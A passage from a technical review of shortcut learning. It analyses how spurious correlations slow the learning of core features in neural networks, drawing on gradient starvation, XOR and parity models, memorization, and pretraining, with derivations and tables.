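While a network's outputs are small, it learns the core feature almost as if the spurious feature were absent. Learning of the core feature slows once the network predicts confidently from the spurious feature, because most examples then have small loss weights.

Suppose the output is m times the spurious feature, with m positive. Every majority example has margin m and loss weight g(m), and every minority example has margin −m and loss weight 1 − g(m). All examples push the core feature in the same direction, so the strength of the push is the average loss weight:

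(1 − ε) g(m) + ε (1 − g(m)) = ε + ρ g(m)

Before training, the spurious margin m is 0 and the push is 1/2. For the birds, a spurious margin of 2 reduces the push to 0.157, less than a third of its starting value. The 95 photographs with matching backgrounds still contain the bird, but the network already classifies them correctly, so each contributes little to the gradient.

### Gradient starvation

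Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a two-layer ReLU network in which every example of one class contains a common feature, and only some of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each identifies the class perfectly. Let α and β measure a neuron's response to the common and the rare feature, and let a be its output weight. If one example in ten contains the rare feature,

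dβ/dt = 0.1 a / (1 + e^(a(α + β)))

As the network learns the common feature, α grows, the denominator grows with it, and β increases more slowly.

They also prove that if training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only the common feature, it is at most 72% confident on an input with only the rare one. This bound is weaker evidence of starvation than it appears. Even if all loss weights stayed equal, the rare feature would grow a tenth as fast as the common one, and the confidence would be about 72%. Starvation explains only how far the confidence falls below that level.

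Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a deep network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which they had brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. The network classified all the test images altered in the same way correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The minority share was zero, meaning that no training image contradicted the brightness cue, so nothing stopped the spurious margin from growing. As it grows, the gradient that trains the core feature can shrink towards zero.

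*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the idea formally for a lazy network trained on the logistic loss with a penalty on the squared weights. The network's features are directions derived from the kernel, and each has a strength. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when each example carries mainly one feature and a little of the other. The definition applies to the end of training, so it doesn't give learning speeds.

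Two curved bands of points in a plane illustrate the effect. When the bands were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate them, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons learned to use the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one. Longer training and several standard forms of regularization did not change this.

If shrinking loss weights cause the problem, a penalty on large outputs should help. When a network can fit every example, the penalized loss is lowest where all margins are equal, so neither group's loss weight falls below the other's. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on colored digits similar to those Chen and colleagues used. With the color correlation reversed at test time, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on gray images. The penalized network still learned color, but it also learned shape.

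They chose the strength of the penalty using the test environment, so these figures are optimistic. The penalty also does not remove other causes of shortcut reliance. Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network trained with such a penalty still favors the majority direction.

### The best output from the spurious feature alone

How far the push on the core feature falls depends on how large m becomes. Qiu and colleagues calculate this by finding the output with the lowest average loss among those that use only the spurious bits. At that output, the pulls of the majority and the minority along the spurious direction cancel. As in Deng and colleagues' model, they cancel when g(m) = ε, so the best spurious-only output is log((1 − ε)/ε) times the spurious feature. For the birds, the margin is 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence that the bird matches its background.

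At this margin, majority examples have loss weight ε and minority examples have loss weight 1 − ε. The push on the core feature is then

(1 − ε) ε + ε (1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε)

Dividing by the starting value of 1/2 gives the slowdown factor, 4ε(1 − ε), which equals 1 − ρ².

The two groups now contribute equally to the push, so the weighted data behave like data with balanced groups. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that, for a neuron that has not yet learned anything, the entire gradient is 4ε(1 − ε) times its gradient on balanced data. The neuron therefore gets no more push towards the spurious bits than towards the irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that one part of the network already gives exactly the best output possible from the spurious feature alone and that the rest outputs approximately zero.

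| Minority share, ε | Best spurious-only margin | Slowdown factor, 4ε(1 − ε) | Time for the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 times as long |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 times as long |

When the minority is small, the factor is close to 4ε, so halving the minority share roughly doubles the time it takes to learn the core feature.

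### The slowdown eases as the core margin grows

The factor 4ε(1 − ε) applies while the network has learned almost none of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculated numerically how the slowdown changes later, assuming that the spurious output keeps adjusting to its best value. The following derivation of the limit is not from their paper.

Suppose the core feature contributes m_c to every margin, while the spurious feature contributes m_s to majority margins and −m_s to minority margins. The spurious output is at its best value when

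(1 − ε) g(m_c + m_s) = ε g(m_c − m_s)

For large margins, g(m) is close to e^(−m). The condition then becomes (1 − ε) e^(−m_s) = ε e^(m_s), so

m_s = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε)

The push on the core feature is the sum of the two sides of the balance condition, which comes to 2√(ε(1 − ε)) e^(−m_c). On balanced data m_s would be 0 and the push would be e^(−m_c). The slowdown factor has therefore relaxed to

2√(ε(1 − ε))

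This is the square root of the earlier factor. Solving the balance condition exactly shows how quickly the change happens:

| Minority share, ε | Core margin 0 | Core margin 2 | Core margin 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The balance condition implies that the best spurious margin falls to half its initial value as the core margin goes to infinity. Qiu and colleagues state instead that it falls to zero.

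For a core feature of high degree, this slowdown eases late. The core margin stays close to zero throughout the long plateau that Barak and colleagues observed with parities, so the stronger slowdown applies during that time.

### Phase II of the XOR analysis

LaBonte and Muthukumar study the period before the spurious output reaches its best value. At the start of their Phase II, the spurious bit x₃ already determines the prediction on almost every string. Each neuron's output weight is close to its spurious weight w₃ in size and sign. If x₃ is +1, only the neurons with positive w₃ are on, and each adds about w₃² to the sum. If x₃ is −1, only those with negative w₃ are on, and each subtracts about w₃².

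The output divided by the number of neurons is about m̄x₃, where m̄ is half the average of w₃² over the whole network. Margins are therefore close to m̄ for majority examples and −m̄ for minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar call these margins "equal and opposite". In their simulations with 100 bits and 50 neurons, this pattern held only when the minority share was small.

With these margins, the spurious weight changes at each step by about

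η w₃ (g(m̄) − ε)

In Phase I, while m̄ is small, the spurious weight grows exponentially at a rate of ρ/2. Once m̄ is well above 1, g(m̄) is close to e^(−m̄) and growth is much slower, so a plot of the weight against time is S-shaped. Growth would stop at g(m̄) = ε, where the network gives the best output possible using only the spurious feature.

The theorem covers only training before that point. Phase II ends when m̄ is on the order of log log d, which makes e^(−m̄) about 1/log(d). This is why the theorem requires ε ≪ 1/log(d). The phase takes on the order of

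(1/η) [ log(1/θ) + log(d)/log log(d) ]

steps. The first term is the time that the spurious weight needs to grow exponentially from its starting size θ to about 1. The second is the time spent in the slow growth that follows.

The signal part, which carries the core feature, grows at each step by at most a constant times

η [ e^(−m̄) w₃² ‖w_sig‖ + θ/(√d log(d)) ]

where w₃ is the largest spurious weight in the network. The factor e^(−m̄) comes from the small loss weights of the majority. (The full proof uses e^(−cm̄) for a constant c below 1, which is a slightly weaker bound.) The minority's contribution to the push is about ε, which is negligible here because ε is far below e^(−m̄).

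The bound contains both e^(−m̄), which shrinks as m̄ grows, and w₃², which grows with m̄. If all spurious weights are similar in size, the product of these two factors increases until m̄ is about 1 and then decreases. In that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar's statement that the suppression only strengthens during Phase II is true of e^(−m̄), but not of the product until m̄ passes about 1.

The proof then bounds the signal's total growth by comparing it with the growth of the spurious weight. Each step multiplies the signal part by at most about 1 + ηe^(−m̄)w₃², up to constants and the small additive term, and increases w₃² by an amount comparable to ηe^(−m̄)w₃². Over the whole phase, w₃² increases by an amount on the order of log log d, so the logarithm of the signal's growth factor is at most a constant times log log d. The signal part therefore grows by at most a power of log d. Since it starts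 Phase II near θ/√d, it remains tiny.

The push on the core feature shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, but the margin grows very slowly with d. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the margin m̄ ends at about 2.2, which leaves the push at about a fifth of its starting value. With a 1% minority, a spurious feature that has reached its best output reduces the push to a twenty-fifth of its starting value.

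For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar replace the full network with idealized equations for one representative neuron. The growth rate of its signal part contains the average loss weight

(1 − ε) g(m_maj) + ε g(m_min)

where m_maj and m_min are the margins of the two groups. Before the neuron has learned any of the core feature, its spurious weight settles where w₃² = log((1 − ε)/ε). The majority margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε) and the minority margin is its negative, so the average loss weight is 2ε(1 − ε). Since it is 1/2 at zero margins, the slowdown factor is again 4ε(1 − ε).

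The growth rate in these equations also contains the square of the neuron's output weight, which has grown along with the spurious weight. The larger output weight partly offsets the effect of the smaller loss weights. Qiu and colleagues' version has no such offset, because the core feature grows in other neurons, whose output weights are still small.

### Measured training times

Qiu and colleagues measured how long a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. They trained networks of 100 hidden neurons online with batches of 64, and counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95. This correlation is the core feature times the predicted sign, averaged over balanced data, so 0.95 corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. Each epoch used 10,000 fresh examples, or about 156 steps. In the main comparisons, they repeated each setting 30 times.

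In the comparison of spurious parities of different degrees, every string had 20 bits, so the core parity alone was equally hard to learn in each case. Lower-degree spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Results varied widely between runs when the spurious degree and the correlation were both high. With staircase functions, the runs were more consistent and the effect of degree was clearer.

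The slowdown factor does not contain the spurious feature's degree, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the network learns a simpler feature sooner, so the core gradient drops earlier. We can put rough numbers on this. Let T_c be the time that the core feature needs without a spurious correlation, and let T_s be the time at which the network learns the spurious feature. If the core feature progresses at full speed until T_s and at the reduced speed afterwards, the total time is

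T_s + (T_c − T_s) / (4ε(1 − ε))

At ε = 0.1, the total is 2.6 times T_c if the network learns the spurious feature a tenth of the way through T_c, and 1.9 times T_c if it does so halfway through.

When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset instead, many parity runs with 20,000 examples ended with a low core correlation. The loss weights may explain why slower learning also requires more data. When the spurious output is at its best value, the core gradient is multiplied by 4ε(1 − ε), but its random variation between examples is multiplied only by the square root of that factor. Measuring the gradient with the same relative accuracy therefore takes 1/(4ε(1 − ε)) times as many examples, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.1. This estimate is not from the paper.

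### Why the delay rises sharply at high correlation

Training time depended little on the correlation until the majority share reached about 0.8, then rose suddenly. Parity runs with a share above 0.9 were much slower than the rest.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the sharp rise. One is the initial-gradient threshold, but this threshold is far too low for parities of degree 4 and 10. It also depends strongly on degree, so if it caused the rise, changing the spurious degree should shift the rise substantially.

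Their other explanation is that spurious neurons are hard to unlearn. The slowdown factor shows one cost of keeping those neurons. As long as they produce the best spurious-only output, the core feature learns at 4ε(1 − ε) times its normal speed. If the network learns the spurious feature almost immediately, the total training time grows as follows:

| Majority share, 1 − ε | Training time, relative to balanced data |
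|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.78 |
| 0.95 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 25.3 |

This curve has no threshold, but it could easily seem to have one because raising the share from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 19% to the training time, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 78%.

The time needed to learn the spurious feature, T_s, makes the bend sharper. The spurious feature's early gradient is proportional to ρ, so when the correlation is weak the network learns it late, when little of the core feature's training remains to be slowed. If, for illustration, T_s is 0.3 T_c/ρ, the total time is 1.05 T_c at a majority share of 0.7, 1.28 T_c at 0.8 and 2.11 T_c at 0.9. In this account, the initial gradient matters because it affects how early the network learns the spurious feature, not because of which feature has the larger gradient at the first step.

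Even with this correction, the predicted time rises smoothly, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe a sudden increase. The slowdown factor probably explains only part of the rise, because it describes neurons that can still learn the core feature and doesn't account for any loss of capacity. If most of the 100 neurons keep encoding the spurious feature, few remain that could learn a parity of degree 10, and starting weights that favor such a parity are rare.

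## Whether the core feature can overtake later in training

A spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature but does not stop it. If the minority share stays fixed and training continues on fresh data, the core feature should eventually overtake the spurious one. On a fixed dataset, the network can instead memorize the minority examples, and the core feature may then never catch up.

### Where spurious growth stops

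While the core feature is still negligible, spurious growth in the XOR model stops at g(m̄) = ε, where m̄ is the majority margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar write this condition with the sigmoid ψ(m) = 1 − g(m), which gives the network's confidence in its prediction:

ψ(m̄) = 1 − ε

At this fixed point, the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. The spurious weight grows when confidence is below that level and shrinks when it is above.

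At the fixed point, the push on the core feature is 2ε(1 − ε), and it stays constant while the core feature is small. Without a minority there is no fixed point, so the spurious margin keeps growing and the push on the core feature keeps shrinking. The shortcut-dominance theorem is close to this case because it requires the minority share to vanish as the dimension grows.

### Deriving the crossing time

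LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate when the core feature overtakes by following one idealized neuron that holds both features. Let w_sp and w_sig be the sizes of its spurious and core parts. Its output weight a has the same size as w_sp, and its margins are

m_maj = |a| (w_sig + w_sp),  m_min = |a| (w_sig − w_sp)

The minority margin becomes positive exactly when w_sig exceeds w_sp, so the crossing is also the moment when minority predictions become correct. With τ = ηt as the measure of time, the two parts follow

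dw_sp/dτ = |a| [(1 − ε) g(m_maj) − ε g(m_min)]

dw_sig/dτ = a² [(1 − ε) g(m_maj) + ε g(m_min)] w_sig

The crossing time, Lemma 5.1 in their paper, takes three steps:

1. Set w_sig to zero. The spurious part then settles where w_sp² = γ*, with γ* = log((1 − ε)/ε).
2. Start from that point with a tiny core part w₀, and ignore its effect on the margins. The bracket in the second equation is 2ε(1 − ε), and a² is γ*. The core part therefore grows exponentially at the rate R = 2ε(1 − ε)γ*.
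3. Find when w₀ e^(Rτ) reaches √γ*. This gives τ* = log(√γ*/w₀) / R.

The paper's simulations use 100 bits and a starting size of 0.01, so a typical core part starts at about 0.01/√100 = 0.001. The learning rate is 0.05.

| Minority share, ε | γ* | R | τ* | Steps, τ*/0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18.5 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84.3 | 1,690 |

Making the minority ten times smaller delays the point at which the core feature overtakes the spurious one by a factor of only 4.6. The loss weights alone would delay it by a factor of about nine, but when the minority is small, the spurious part settles at a larger value and the output weight grows with it, which offsets part of the delay.

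Removing the minority has a far larger effect. With ε = 0, a case not in the paper, the same equations give w_sig ≈ w₀ e^(w_sp²/2), while w_sp² grows only about logarithmically with time. The crossing comes at roughly τ = 1/(2w₀²), or about ten million steps in this example. With even a small fixed minority, the crossing time is a multiple of log(1/w₀) instead of a power of 1/w₀.

### Why the lemma does not contradict the theorem

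According to the theorem, the shortcut dominates up to a time of order log d, and according to the lemma, the core feature should eventually overtake it. These results are consistent because the core feature overtakes the shortcut later when the minority is smaller.

The core part starts at about θ/√d, where θ is the starting size of a neuron's weights. If θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, then log(1/w₀) is about ½ log d. For small ε, R is about 2ε log(1/ε), so

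τ* ≈ log d / (4ε log(1/ε))

For a fixed minority share, this is a fixed multiple of log d. With the exact R, the multiple is about 1.3 for a 10% minority, 5.5 for 1% and 36 for 0.1%. The theorem requires ε to tend to zero as d grows. The multiple then tends to infinity, and the crossing falls outside the period the theorem covers.

### How far to trust the lemma

Two of the lemma's simplifications matter little. First, it ignores how the growing core part changes the margins. These changes are proportional to w_sig, so they become important only near the crossing, and LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate that they shift the crossing by an amount that does not depend on w₀. Second, the lemma starts with the spurious part already at its fixed point. Growing from 0.01 to that point takes roughly another 250 steps with a 10% minority and 220 with a 1% minority, which moves the crossings to about steps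 620 and 1,910.

The lemma is clearly wrong when the shortcut is weak. R peaks at about 0.45, near a minority share ε of 18%, and then falls to zero as ε approaches 50%. The predicted crossing therefore comes later at 40% than at 10%, and there is none at 50%. But at 50% there is no shortcut, and Glasgow proved that the network then learns XOR quickly. The error comes from tying the output weight a to the spurious part w_sp. A weak shortcut keeps w_sp small, which keeps a small, so the core part grows slowly because its growth is proportional to a². In a real network, a stays close to the length of the neuron's full input weight vector, including the core part.

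A deeper problem with putting both features in one neuron is that the lemma's rule for the core part comes from an upper bound in the proof, which LaBonte and Muthukumar treat as an equality. If the spurious bit x₃ dominates the neuron, the true push on the core part should be close to zero, because flipping the core bits almost never switches the neuron on or off.

In the simulations, the core feature grows in other neurons, whose spurious weights are small. For a neuron that points mainly along the core direction, the gradient formula gives a growth rate of about √2 ε(1 − ε) when the spurious output is at its best value. Unlike R, this rate keeps rising as ε approaches 1/2. The last column below uses this rate to estimate when such a neuron's core part reaches √γ*. This estimate is not from the paper.

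| Minority share, ε | R | Steps according to the lemma | Steps with a separate core neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 1,690 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 530 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 370 | 1,150 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 320 | 620 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 660 | 380 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 5,300 | 300 |

Both estimates start with a core part of 0.001 and the spurious output already at its best value. This makes the last column too pessimistic, because a core neuron grows faster before the spurious output reaches that value. Even so, the lemma probably understates the delay for very small minorities and overstates it for large ones.

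The estimate for separate neurons also assumes that some neurons still respond to the core bits, which is not guaranteed. Suppose x₃ alone determines whether each neuron is on. For a given value of x₃, the output is then a linear function of the other bits, and no linear function of two bits helps predict their XOR. Once the spurious output reaches its best value, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, so gradient descent stops making progress. The Phase I proof shows that in high dimensions every neuron comes close to this state.

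No one has proved that the core feature overtakes the spurious one when the minority share is fixed and d is very large. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence preliminary. They propose studying the infinite-width limit, where one could follow the whole distribution of neurons instead of a single representative neuron.

### Simulations with a fixed minority share

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of ten neurons on strings of 100 bits. They tested several minority shares, as well as data with no spurious correlation. When the minority was large enough, several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500, and more neurons learned it when the minority was larger. With 50 neurons and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

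This timing is of the same order as the lemma's prediction of about 620 steps for a 10% minority. It is only a rough check, because the timing is for when the network picks up the core feature, while the lemma predicts when that feature overtakes the spurious one. In a short run, a slow crossing also looks the same as no crossing. By the lemma's estimate, the core feature would overtake within 1,000 steps with a 10% minority but not with a 1% minority. The paper's largest simulations use 1,000 bits, so they provide little evidence about very high dimensions.

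In one of the runs with a larger minority, the spurious weights grew exponentially and then shrank. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the weights overshot their fixed point and that their decline then allowed the core feature to grow. But the equation for the spurious weight alone does not allow an overshoot at this learning rate. Near the fixed point, each step closes a fraction ηR (at most about 2%) of the remaining gap, so the weight approaches the fixed point from below without passing it. The growing core feature is a likelier cause of the decline, since LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that it pushes the spurious weight below its fixed point. If so, the core feature starts to grow before the spurious weights shrink, although their decline may then speed up core learning.

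A different theoretical model learns the features in the same order. In *Bias in Motion* (2024), a fixed "teacher" vector generates the labels, and a "student" classifier learns from them by SGD. The student first aligns almost perfectly with the spurious direction, then turns away from it and aligns almost perfectly with the teacher.

The XOR result also extends to harder core features, at least in experiments. Qiu and colleagues report that online training eventually fits the core feature perfectly even with a majority share of 99%.

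### Memorization on a fixed dataset

Fitting the minority examples one by one, which only a fixed dataset allows, removes the force that holds the spurious feature at its fixed point. Once the network has memorized the minority, g(m_min) is near zero, and the net pull along the spurious direction is

(1 − ε) g(m_maj)

which is always positive. The spurious margin starts growing again, and training then resembles the case with no minority at all. The outcome depends on whether the network learns the core feature before it memorizes the minority, so small minorities and difficult core features make failure more likely.

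*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) studies a simple classification problem whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and extra dimensions that can identify individual examples. The model relies on the spurious feature first, whether or not it can memorize examples. If it cannot memorize them, it later shifts to the core feature and classifies both the majority and minority groups perfectly. If it can, it uses the extra dimensions to fit the minority group and reaches zero training loss without needing the core feature.

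*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studies models large enough to fit all their training data, and proposes that training favors the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. In its simulations, both features are noisy, so a model that uses either one must memorize some examples. Models used the spurious feature and memorized the minority only when the minority was small and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background must memorize only 240 of the 4,795 images.

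This memorization may happen in a small part of the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that is critical for fitting the minority examples. The paper attributes high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on the minority examples to memorization by these few neurons.

The fixed-data experiments of Qiu and colleagues fit this account. With 20,000 examples, whether a parity run ended with a low core correlation depended heavily on its random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, majority shares above 90% still substantially harmed learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also trained a network on 60,000 examples with a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and a 10% minority. Its final core correlation was 0.56 (78% accuracy), compared with 0.76 (88% accuracy) for a network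 trained on balanced data. The balanced network also fell well short of 100% accuracy, so limited data explains part of the failure and the spurious feature makes it worse.

### Image networks trained from random weights

On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights hardly learn to recognize the birds. Qiu and colleagues report that such networks fail to learn the core feature entirely. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), a vision transformer trained from scratch had an average accuracy of 65.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 4.5%.

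The hidden features can be poor as well as the output weights. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on 4,795 bird photographs was not competitive with pretrained networks even after last-layer retraining, so its hidden features were worse. The shortcut may not be the only cause, because that is very few photographs for learning to recognize birds from scratch. The gap between random and pretrained starts was much smaller on photographs of faces labeled by hair color.

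The core feature can also catch up when the dataset is fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-20 on images whose top half showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third.

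With 1% or 5% of the training images in the minority, the networks learned the core feature well. Refitting the output weights brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained without the spurious half. With no minority images, the original networks had 0% worst-group accuracy, but refitting recovered high accuracy for the two easier core features, though not for cars and trucks. The hidden layers can therefore learn a good deal about an easy core feature without any minority examples, because the network also learns that feature from majority examples until it becomes confident.

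### What pretraining changes

Pretrained networks rely on the shortcut much less than randomly initialized ones. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, pretraining raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 4.5% to 80.1%. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were less sensitive to both the difficulty of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label, and that their predictions followed the spurious feature less throughout training.

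The main reason is that these networks start out with much of the core feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs but not on Waterbirds, and fitted only its output weights on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the hidden layers on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to only 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained on a collection that includes many of the same bird species, the same step raised accuracy from 94% to 94.3%.

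Pretraining raises w₀ in the crossing-time lemma. With a 5% minority and a learning rate of 0.05, raising w₀ from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts the crossing time from about 530 steps to about 90. The formula describes a single idealized neuron, so these figures only illustrate the effect of a head start.

A pretrained network can have good core features even when the training set has no minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different minority shares, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain gray background.

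| Minority share in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The correlation strongly affected how much the networks used the background, but barely affected how well they recognized birds when the background was removed. This affects how to interpret Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run. Their pretrained ResNet-50 probably had useful bird features from the start, so much of its later improvement on the worst group may have come from giving those features more weight. The two-layer theories instead describe a network that has to learn its core feature almost from scratch.

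Pretraining can also introduce new shortcuts. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Pretraining made the networks less dependent on the color yellow but more dependent on human faces in the background.

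## Separate spurious and core neurons, and why the spurious ones stay

A network that has learned the core feature usually still contains the spurious one. In small networks, different neurons tend to encode the two features, and the output weights determine how much each feature contributes to the prediction.

### How the neurons divide

Qiu and colleagues classified the neurons of trained networks as spurious or core, depending on whether their input weights late in training were larger on the spurious bits or the core bits. They then followed individual neurons through training, for parities of degree 4 and 10 and for staircases of degree 7 and 14, with a 10% minority in both cases.

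A spurious neuron's weights on the spurious bits jump early in training, when the network learns the spurious feature, and almost all spurious neurons keep these weights. The core neurons don't go through this early jump, and their weights on the core bits grow later. The network therefore learns the core feature mostly with neurons it didn't use for the spurious feature.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar division between core and spurious neurons in a four-layer network trained on staircases of degree 10 and 14. They classified the neurons layer by layer, starting from the input. Neurons in each hidden layer took their input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

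The neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR networks split in the same way when the minority was large enough. Those with large core weights had small spurious weights, and vice versa.

Nobody has proved that this separation must occur. Qiu and colleagues assume it in their analysis of late training, and expect it would be hard to prove that the two groups stay separate. LaBonte and Muthukumar present it as an empirical finding.

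Their Phase I theorem makes the separation harder to explain, because in high dimensions the spurious weight comes to dominate every neuron. Any core neurons would have to lose their spurious weight later, which is not how core neurons usually form in the parity and staircase runs. The XOR simulations use at most 1,000 bits, which may be few enough that the spurious weight doesn't dominate every neuron.

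### Weaker evidence from image networks

In an image network, the input weights don't show which feature a neuron has learned. Qiu and colleagues therefore refitted the output layer twice on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons that received a sizable output weight each time. They used Waterbirds, faces labeled by hair color, and images that stack a spurious picture on a core one.

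| Dataset | Neurons used for core | Neurons used for spurious | Used for both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Stacked images | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Faces | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

They take the small overlaps as evidence of two separate subnetworks, but the overlaps are slightly larger than chance would produce, which weakens that argument. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average overlap between two random sets of these sizes drawn from the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The paper names this architecture for the first two datasets, and the figure for faces assumes it too.

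Removing the shared neurons reduced accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.0% for predicting the bird and from 91.3% to 90.8% for predicting the background. This shows that the network can supply each feature without the shared neurons. But a neuron used for one feature may still respond to the other, since a classifier can leave out a neuron when others carry the same information.

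A more recent test has the same weakness. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on colored digits and refitted its output layer separately for digit and color, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three were used for digit and a different one for color. But a neuron chosen at random would also differ from the three digit neurons 91% of the time. The evidence from bit strings is stronger because the input weights there directly show what each neuron responds to.

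### Why a spurious neuron stops learning the core feature

Lemma 4 of Qiu and colleagues gives a condition under which a spurious neuron receives no gradient on the core bits. It assumes that the network's output is m_s times the spurious feature plus m_c times the core feature. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the neuron's spurious weights are so much larger than its core weights that the spurious bits alone decide whether it is on.
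2. Hold the spurious bits fixed and look at one group, majority or minority. Every example in it now has the same label and the same loss weight, and the neuron is on for all of them or for none.
3. The push on a core bit is then proportional to the average value of that bit. Since the core feature is a parity of at least two bits, knowing its value says nothing about any single bit, and the average is zero.

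The neuron can go on adjusting its spurious weights, but it can't begin to learn the core parity.

For step 1, the lemma requires the sizes of the core weights to add up to less than the size of each spurious weight. This is enough for one spurious bit, but the contributions of several can cancel. Suppose a neuron has two spurious weights of 1 and core weights whose sizes add up to 0.5. When the two spurious bits have opposite signs, they contribute 0, and the core bits decide whether the neuron is on. The condition should instead compare the core weights with the smallest size the spurious bits' total can have. Suitable biases can also fix the problem. In the layer-wise construction for parities of even degree, the biases keep the spurious total at least one full weight away from zero.

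Step 3 fails for staircases because their first bit is correlated with the whole feature, so a spurious neuron still receives a weak push on the first core bit. Spurious neurons do stay spurious in the staircase runs, but Lemma 4 can't explain why.

When the lemma does apply, the core feature has to grow in other neurons. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small network might have too few of these left to ever learn it. The number of neurons needed must depend on the feature, since ten were enough for XOR but starting weights suited to a parity of degree 10 are much rarer.

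### The best spurious margin does not fall to zero

Lemma 4 explains why spurious neurons don't turn into core neurons, but not why they keep contributing to the output. They keep contributing because the spurious feature still lowers the training loss after the network has learned the core feature.

With core margin m_c and spurious margin m_s, the average loss is

L = (1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−m_c − m_s)) + ε log(1 + e^(−m_c + m_s))

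For a fixed m_c, this is a convex function of m_s. Setting its slope to zero gives the balance condition that also determines the slowdown factor. If we write A = e^(m_c) and u = e^(m_s), the condition becomes a quadratic equation,

εA u² − ρu − (1 − ε)A = 0

whose positive solution is

u = [ρ + √(ρ² + 4ε(1 − ε)A²)] / (2εA)

At A = 1, this gives the best spurious-only margin. As A grows, the margin falls towards half that value, the limit derived earlier:

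| Minority share, ε | Core margin 0 | Core margin 1 | Core margin 2 | Core margin 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

Qiu and colleagues expect the margin to stay positive only because training is finite. But for large m_c, the loss is close to

e^(−m_c) [(1 − ε) e^(−m_s) + ε e^(m_s)]

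The core margin scales the whole loss but doesn't change which spurious margin minimizes it. At ε = 0.1, the loss is 40% lower at the best spurious margin than at a spurious margin of zero, however large the core margin is. Longer training would therefore not remove the spurious feature, which strengthens the main conclusion that it persists.

The spurious margin may also take a long time to reach its best value, because the slope of the loss that pulls it down becomes very small as the core margin grows. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the spurious margin is still 2.20. The slope pulls it down with a strength of 0.042 when the core margin is 2, but only 0.0019 when the core margin is 6. At the start of training, the slope pushed the spurious margin up with a strength of 0.4.

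### Strong correlations persist and weak ones fade

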